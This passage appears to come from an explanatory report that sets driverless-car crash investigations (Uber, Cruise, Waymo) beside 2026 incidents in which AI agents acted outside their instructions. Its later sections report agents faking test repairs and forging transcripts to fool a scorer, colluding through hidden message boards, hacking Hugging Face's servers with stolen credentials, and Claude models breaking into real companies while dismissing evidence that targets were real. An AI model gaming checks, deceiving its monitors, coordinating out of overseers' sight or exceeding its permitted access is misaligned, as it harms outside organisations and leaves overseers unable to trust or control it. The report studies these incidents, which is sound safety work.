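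The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras inside its cars but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed hers. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

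The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But the NTSB described her inattention as a typical effect of supervising automation that usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. Another operator might well have become distracted too, so the company's choices deserve more attention than their listing as a contributing factor suggests.

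The pedestrian's behaviour and the road also contributed. She had taken methamphetamine and was crossing where signs prohibited it, but a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, after changing the software and how it ran the tests.

| Before the crash | After the crash |
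|---|---|
| The software discards a person's earlier positions when it reclassifies her | It keeps them |
| It does not expect people to cross outside a crosswalk | It treats this as a possible goal |
| It waits for one second before emergency braking | It brakes without the wait |
| It brakes hard only if that will prevent the collision | It also brakes hard to reduce the impact |
| Volvo's automatic braking is off | It stays on |
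| One operator, with few checks | Two operators, and a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away |
| No safety department | A separate department under an experienced safety manager |

In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber also found that removing the one-second wait did not cause more false alarms. But it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the original concern about false alarms may still have been right at 45 mph.

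### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise (2024) published two investigations into the San Francisco crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and drew lessons for safety engineers, which neither firm had set out to do.

The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and its driver later fled. Cruise's software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that one would hit the other. It began to lose track of her after the Nissan hit her.

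She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's crash. But Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's own analysis in which braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier for the trolley problem, with the same delay and braking, a car travelling at 18.4 mph (30 km/h) needs 6.7 metres to stop. The Cruise car had about 6.6, so it would have hit her at no more than walking pace. Instead, it sent its first braking command only a quarter of a second before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Prompt braking might not have prevented the impact, but it would probably have made it much less severe.

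The car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second. To work out where it had been hit, its software used the last recorded position of the object in front. Just before the impact, the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map.

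The car drove forward and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body's resistance made a wheel spin, and the software stopped the car because its wheels were turning at different speeds. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over.

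Engineers call a stable stop of this kind a minimal risk condition. Moving a damaged car out of traffic is sensible, but not if somebody may be underneath it. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for remote staff to approve before it moved again. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, and executives were focused on news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. That day they met officials, including those from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud to either regulator. A poor internet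 connection probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise never told journalists about the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, in part, as Cruise acknowledged, for failing to disclose that the car had moved again.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead them. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm, which described Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, which makes the firm's conclusion about Cruise's intent hard to accept.

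Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. Cruise also recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every accident report, and that the company question witnesses and remote staff promptly. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, so Cruise never tested these changes in a large driverless service.

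### Faults, limits and the safety case

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault in the Cruise car, and Uber's system had reported no failures in Tempe. Engineers distinguish such failures from a design that isn't good enough for the situation, which can also cause a serious crash.

The ISO 26262 standard covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a sensor that stops working or software that doesn't meet its specification. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car will be in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. The ratings determine how rigorously they must develop and test the components involved. Nobody in a driverless car is ready to take over, so engineers can't rely on a driver's quick reaction to justify a lower rating.

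ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as its designers intended. Koopman calls the weaknesses behind such harm "functional insufficiencies". Engineers look for the conditions that expose them, such as a pedestrian half-hidden beneath the bumper, and then redesign the system or keep it away from those conditions. They also test for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

Most of what went wrong in both crashes falls under this standard, but the two companies had different reasons to expect trouble. Uber's operators routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained its operators to look out for them. Its software still made no allowance for this known danger. At Cruise, some staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an unusual crash. The distinction between faults and limits isn't always clear, however.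 The mislabelled lane edge in Cruise's map was a mistake in the data, but Koopman argues that a car must cope with such mistakes because maps will always contain some.

UL 4600, a standard whose principal author was Koopman, calls for companies to bring all this together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company might claim that its car does not endanger people who cross outside crosswalks, and argue that the car detects them early, keeps track of where they have been and slows down when uncertainty is high. The evidence would include track tests, simulations and records from the road. UL 4600 requires the company to consider a long list of hazards and to revise its argument when events on the road contradict it. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests.

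To write a safety case, Uber would have had to explain why one operator was enough to compensate for software with known limits. Its argument might have been poor, because people who want to launch a product can usually find reasons to think it is safe. An independent assessor can challenge those reasons, but the surest way to check whether the cars are safe is to measure how often they hurt people.

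### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the most detailed record. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crash rate with that of human drivers on comparable roads. This human benchmark comes from police records in the same areas, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

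Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, regardless of fault.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
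| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The reduction in the last row is presumably smaller because a careful car can't do much about a driver who runs into it from behind. But the table doesn't show which vehicle ran into which, and a driverless car that brakes unexpectedly could also contribute to such crashes.

An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarised its findings as 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections. The percentages have hardly changed although the mileage is now almost five times as large, so the early results were probably not due to chance.

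Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a reduction of 55 crashes. This implies that its cars were in about three such crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Chance could easily have made a number as small as three higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time, runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes for the underlying average. That corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo also leaves cases out of this count while it waits for a police report. Even if three crashes were left out, the reduction would still be about 90%.

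Most other reasonable changes to the method also leave a large reduction. Waymo adjusts the human rate of injury crashes upward because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The result varies more by city, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human benchmark is much higher in San Francisco. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for measuring Waymo's effect on road safety in these cities, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

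Outside checks are limited, partly because Waymo took part in some of them. Its researchers and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo publishes its crash identifiers, mileage and benchmarks so that other researchers can repeat the calculations. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates still call the data incomplete.

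Other companies provide much less data for comparison. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees supervising from inside the cars, and in its federal crash reports that year it withheld descriptions of the crashes as confidential. Waymo's results therefore can't be generalized to all driverless cars. Cruise used similar sensors on some of the same streets, but one of its cars dragged a woman underneath it.

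### Recalls and investigations

Injury rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district counted about twenty illegal passes, several after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. None of the passes in either city injured a child, but Waymo issued a recall in December, and the NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

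Later that January, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle and had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo calculated the human figure with its own model and assumed that the human would have been driving just as fast, but a careful driver might have slowed down on seeing a school at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and time.

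Waymo's earlier recalls followed stranger mistakes. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because a tow truck was pulling it at an angle and the software mispredicted where it would go. In May 2024 a car drove into a telephone pole in an alley. Another recall followed a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains. A human driver would rarely make these mistakes, which is one reason engineers can infer little about which unusual crashes remain from a car's ability to avoid common ones. A software recall usually means sending the cars an update, which can spread a correction or a mistake to the whole fleet.

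Cars that stop can also cause harm. Koopman notes that driverless cars had repeatedly got in the way of San Francisco's emergency services before the Cruise crash. In December 2025 a power cut in the city knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars came to a standstill. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them.

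Waymo says its remote staff give the car extra information while the car continues to do the driving. This works well when one car is confused, but is less reliable when hundreds need help at once. A crash may also be over before anybody can respond, as it nearly was in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rates therefore describe the cars and their support staff together, under conditions in which the staff could usually keep up.

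### What can 271 million miles show?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked out how much. Suppose that deaths happen independently at a rate of R per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then approximately e^(−Rn). To show with confidence C that the true rate is below R, a fleet must drive far enough for such a clean record to be unlikely at that rate:

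n = −ln(1 − C) / R

Kalra and Paddock used figures in which human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3.00 divided by 0.0000000109). Waymo was less than four million miles short of this distance in June 2026. It drives millions of miles a week, so it has almost certainly passed it by now.

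But the formula only works for a record with no deaths, and Waymo's includes one. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the human figures count deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Researchers could exclude crashes that Waymo didn't cause, but they would have to remove similar crashes from the human figures too, and police records often make that difficult.

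The figure of 1.09 is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It covers all roads, including fast rural ones, while Waymo's comparison is limited to city streets. It measures deaths per mile, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles' involvement in crashes, so a fatal collision between two cars would count twice in a comparable figure for human drivers. The software has changed many times since the first of those miles, and an old version's clean record is weak evidence that a new one is safe.

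Even 275 million miles without a death would establish only an upper limit on a fleet's death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the margin of error shrinks slowly as deaths accumulate. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths, and it doesn't list deaths separately.

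Its cars have driven enough miles to show a large reduction in injury crashes on the streets and in the weather they drive in. They had 7 crashes with pedestrians when 93 were expected, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The data can't show how the cars would perform in snow, because it hardly ever snows in the cities where they operate.

By the same formula, Cruise's lack of pedestrian injuries before the October crash could easily have been luck. The crash caused the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, according to Quinn Emanuel. At Waymo's human benchmark, ordinary drivers would injure about two pedestrians over that distance. Cruise's record showed practically nothing about deaths, because human drivers would cause only about 0.05 deaths in five million miles.

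### Malfunctions, hackers and hard choices

Drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey worried most about malfunction. The worry is reasonable in the everyday sense of the word, since a car that drives off with somebody trapped underneath has malfunctioned. If the drivers meant a broken part, neither crash supports the worry.

A driverless car can fail because its sensors miss something or because it doesn't properly use what they detect, and these problems need different remedies. People who picture a broken sensor will want a spare, but a spare would have made no difference in Tempe, where working sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. In San Francisco, better sensor coverage around the front bumper might have helped, but the car also failed to use what its side camera was recording.

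Neither investigation found evidence of a hacker. The best-known attack on a car was a 2015 demonstration in which two security researchers took control of a Jeep with a human driver, leading to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. The crash record doesn't rule out hacking as a serious danger. Kalra and Paddock's formula treats deaths as independent events, but an attacker who gained access to a company's software could affect a whole fleet on the same day. No number of safe miles beforehand would reveal that possibility. The power cut in San Francisco was a much milder example of many cars failing together.

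The fear of a car that decides whom to kill is the furthest from what happened. Uber's software never recognised a pedestrian, and Cruise's had lost track of one, so neither could have compared victims. The closest thing to a moral choice came several seconds before the Cruise crash, while the woman was still walking across the taxi's lane. The software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow down for people in crosswalks. Goodall considers everyday decisions like this more important than the trolley problem, and Cruise's engineers had in effect made this one for every car in the fleet.

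## What goes wrong when AI systems act outside their instructions?

When an AI agent does something nobody asked for, investigators have a transcript of its actions and of the reasoning it wrote while it worked, which developers call its chain of thought. The transcript is easier to read than a driverless car's sensor log, but investigators can trust it less because a model doesn't write down everything that influences it.

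Four kinds of failure come closest to the public's picture of runaway AI. An agent may earn a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It may apply a lesson from its training in a situation where doing so causes harm. It may deceive whoever checks its work. It may also act on systems that its task didn't cover. All four probably contributed to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

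### Scores that reward the wrong result

The office-cleaning robot that switches off its camera is an imaginary case of specification gaming. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real one, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

An AI agent's score can rise while its work gets worse. Suppose a company gives an agent eight hours to repair 20 faults in a program. Each fault has one automated test, and the company trains the agent by giving it a point for each test the program then passes. A real repair takes 30 minutes. A fake repair, which makes the program pass the test but leaves the fault in place, takes six. In eight hours the agent could make 16 real repairs and score 16, but it could fake all 20 in two hours and score 20 without fixing anything.

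| What the agent does | Tests passed | Faults repaired | Hours used | Score if each hour costs half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs 16 faults | 16 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Repairs 15 and fakes 5 | 20 | 15 | 8 | 16 |
| Fakes all 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 19 |

The agent raises its score from 16 to 20 by faking five repairs, but it repairs one fewer fault. It would also pass 20 tests if it faked every repair, so even a small reward for speed makes faking them all the best strategy. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want anything, because reinforcement learning, which companies use for much of this training, strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score.

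The company could check for fakes. If a check catches each fake with probability p, and the agent then loses the point and pays a penalty of L points, the average value of a fake is

(1 − p) − pL = 1 − p(1 + L)

With a penalty of one point for being caught, an agent gains on average by faking unless the check catches at least half of the fakes. This matters most when a fault cannot be repaired, because honest work then earns nothing. If the agent could earn half a point by reporting that the task is impossible, the check would need to catch only a quarter of them. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of rewards for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

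Cheating of this kind is common on long tasks. AI agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a report by METR, which tests AI systems. Some of the agents' apparent skill on such tasks therefore came from cheating.

### Lessons that spread too far

A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a score that was right for the training tasks, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a mild example from February. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the model Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had none. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

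Anthropic then tested whether cheating could spread in the same way. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then put the model in simulated scenarios, some based on that summer's incidents, where another language model supplied the results of each action. The trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack simulated outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

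The comparison with the untrained version is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers chose only flawed environments. However, Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of its production environments that spring, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

OpenAI found something similar while training the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. The company trains some agents to work together, but agents that were supposed to work alone also began leaving messages for one another, and the most serious forms of this became more common as a training run went on. OpenAI believes the behavior spread from the teamwork training, but it hasn't reported testing whether the messages stop without that training.

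### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability.

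The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible under the rules. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for others. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

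By then, many agents had worked out their secret codes using a forbidden method. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject those codes, so they searched Hugging Face for information about it. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify these motives and didn't have time to check its labels in detail. The exact counts are therefore doubtful, especially because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

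The attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing, because the scorer they were trying to fool did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so an agent that already had the right code could have submitted it and received full marks.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Some agents also copied private test data to a public page. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected, although the agents later gained control of part of its research network.

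Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it anyway. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack. A few refused. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would manipulate a real person. So the agents still observed some ethical limits while breaking into a company's servers. None of them alerted a human, and the investigators' search found at most six that had considered it.

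### Did the agents try to deceive people?

The agents put a lot of work into falsifying their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents were clearly interested in tampering in at least 20% of them. At least 96, or about 7%, contained faked records of commands or their results. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a successful forgery would have been much harder to notice.

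The agents' written reasoning was mostly about fooling the imagined scorer and getting past automatic security checks. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, though there were exceptions, such as an agent that gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious code it had submitted to Hugging Face. Deceiving machines is also a concern, because no person could read this many transcripts and companies rely on machines to supervise agents.

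According to URIBurner's summary of METR's analysis, about 25 of 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour involved deception, and five could have fooled users even on closer review. METR analysed known incidents, so these figures don't show how often agents deceive people in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing tests of its own Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate is probably higher for models that had a real opportunity to break in, because the total includes every run in which internet access was possible.

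An outside partner had built the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude had internet access, although it had been told in its instructions that it didn't. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

| Model | Consequence | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
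| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

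In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It withdrew that judgement in a later assessment and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty tests. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, with altered evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when there was clearer evidence that the target was real, but its actions hardly changed until that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it found hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

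The research model had looked like the best behaved of the three, and in July Anthropic saw it as a hopeful sign that the model had stopped. But when the researchers restarted it, it continued the attack in most runs, so the original result may have been luck.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of a faulty test whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% therefore doesn't show how often they would attack a real company.

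Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its own beliefs. The same caution applies to the Hugging Face attack, because the evidence about the agents' motives also comes mainly from what they wrote.

### The model, the test and the staff

Each company made mistakes that gave its models the opportunity to do harm, and was slow to notice the result.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
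|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Agents attacked outside systems, often after writing that this was out of scope | Models explained away evidence that targets were real, or assumed they had permission |
| The test | Impossible tasks, unknown security flaws and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Open internet, instructions that denied it, and no stated limits on targets |
| Detection | Staff missed signs from late May and connected the attack to their agents on 20 July | Staff found the incidents in July and August, up to about seven months late |

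OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and tests resumed on 7 July. The managers handling the outage hadn't understood the significance of the message board. Axios reported these missed signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

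Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed test. That is probably true, but the models' behavior was still faulty. Similarly, an attentive operator could have prevented the Tempe crash, but Uber's software would have been no better at predicting a pedestrian's path. Better tests would reduce the harm soonest, but retraining is still necessary because agents will eventually encounter a mistake that nobody has corrected.

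Better monitoring would also help, though probably less than the companies estimate. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company improved that system after learning what to look for. Staff had also received an alert in June and let the run continue. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

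### How close was this to runaway AI?

Like the runaway AI that people fear, OpenAI's agents acted against their developers' wishes, and they harmed a real company. They also worked together, dividing up the work, recruiting one another and persuading some agents to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, 66 showed an interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login details, which resembles the pursuit of resources that Bostrom predicted.

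But the agents could be stopped. Most of those on the message board shut down early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't intervene during the attack because it didn't know it was happening. The attack did serious harm to Hugging Face's security, but nobody has reported injuries or lasting damage. One agent decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, although it went on using stolen credentials.

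The agent showed no evident hostility either. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article, published on 29 July, also argues that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues published a month later contradict the claim that it didn't know, since many agents described the attack as unauthorised. The claim that it was just completing a task fits the evidence better, but it isn't very comforting, since the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could also do harm without being hostile.

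The circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, given some of them impossible tasks and removed the usual safeguards. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure was more than 100 times lower with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. These are the companies' own assessments, but they are good reasons not to expect a customer's chatbot to attack somebody.

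They are less reassuring about what happens inside the companies, where staff test the most capable models with fewer protections. OpenAI has also described a model that took unauthorised actions during internal use on tasks that could run for a long time. After adding safeguards, the company replayed some of those cases, caught considerably more of the bad actions, and judged the ones it missed to be minor.

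One of the three investigators was much more alarmed, and in the blog Planned Obsolescence called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also called it a warning shot. The prediction that it might be the last is hard to test. More capable agents could hide their actions better, but the July agents left an enormous record, and companies now know what to look for. The incident more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that existing agents can cooperate on a harmful project for days without any person directing them.

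### What made the companies slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. The dates of the pauses help show whether the companies were responding to incidents, publicity or public opinion.

| Decision | When the company made it | When it published an account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves staff to security and freezes changes to its training environments | April | 31 August |
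| OpenAI shuts down the ExploitGym test | 20 July | 21 July, with details on 26 August |
| Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests | 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | After the July attack | 18 August |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments for several weeks | After the July disclosures | 31 August |

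In April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company says it did so because attackers might target its new models and because its own use of agents was growing. Public reaction to the July incidents can't explain the move, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported it in September as if it were a response to the summer's events. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. In the April work, the company also largely overlooked outside tests, where the incidents occurred.

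Incidents explain the later decisions much better than public fear does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's pause mainly to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic's review followed a competitor's disclosure. Such a disclosure can show a company that its own tests may be faulty, whether or not the public is frightened.

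Public opinion does not explain the timing of the pauses well. Unease about the speed of AI was already widespread in February, months before OpenAI's pause, and the September polls came after both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused. Neither company used its pause to win early approval. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's pause on 2 September, weeks after it had begun. However, companies naturally say that safety concerns motivated them, and they could have expected a hostile reaction without mentioning it.

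In May and June, OpenAI's agents were already sending forbidden messages and reaching the internet. The company repaired some systems but didn't pause its main training. In July, similar behaviour harmed another company, which disclosed the break-in before anyone knew who was responsible. OpenAI paused training only after that. The harm and the publicity came at about the same time, so it's impossible to tell which did more to prompt the pause. Also, the managers who could have ordered a pause earlier may not have understood the signs in May and June.

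Evidence from before the publicity also worried Anthropic. On 14 August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the assessment covered the period to 15 July, six days before OpenAI's disclosure. But Anthropic knew about its own incidents by the time it published the assessment, so they could have influenced the rating.

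OpenAI reported that the pauses caused great expense and delayed its research, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It estimates that its new monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. That rule would probably have stopped the June run.

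### A safety case for training

OpenAI has started to apply reasoning like a carmaker's safety case to its unreleased models. It kept its largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment and checked its safeguards. It now requires Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use, and says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough.

A safety case for a training run would need to show at least that the model can't reach outside systems, that staff would quickly notice and stop it if it did, and that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI would have had trouble showing any of this in June, because agents had already reached the internet, staff had let a suspicious run continue, and forbidden communication had become more common during training. To write a safety case, somebody would have had to collect these facts in one place, which apparently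 nobody did before the attack.

An outside assessor would need enough access to challenge the company's argument. Uber couldn't choose the questions the NTSB asked about the Tempe crash, but OpenAI and its investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. Their questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such causes, even if it takes months. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

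Better access would not fix weak evidence. Hundreds of agents that copy one another's behaviour don't fail independently, so a calculation like Kalra and Paddock's wouldn't work for them. A model may also act differently when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's, so a safety case based on them would have supported releasing the model.

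## Do public worries match experts' rankings, recorded incidents and published research?

Investigators spent weeks on the attack on Hugging Face, but most AI failures get no such attention. Judging whether people fear the right things therefore requires broader evidence. It can help to compare the public's worries with the risks experts rank highest, the incidents recorded in databases, and the research published on AI safety.

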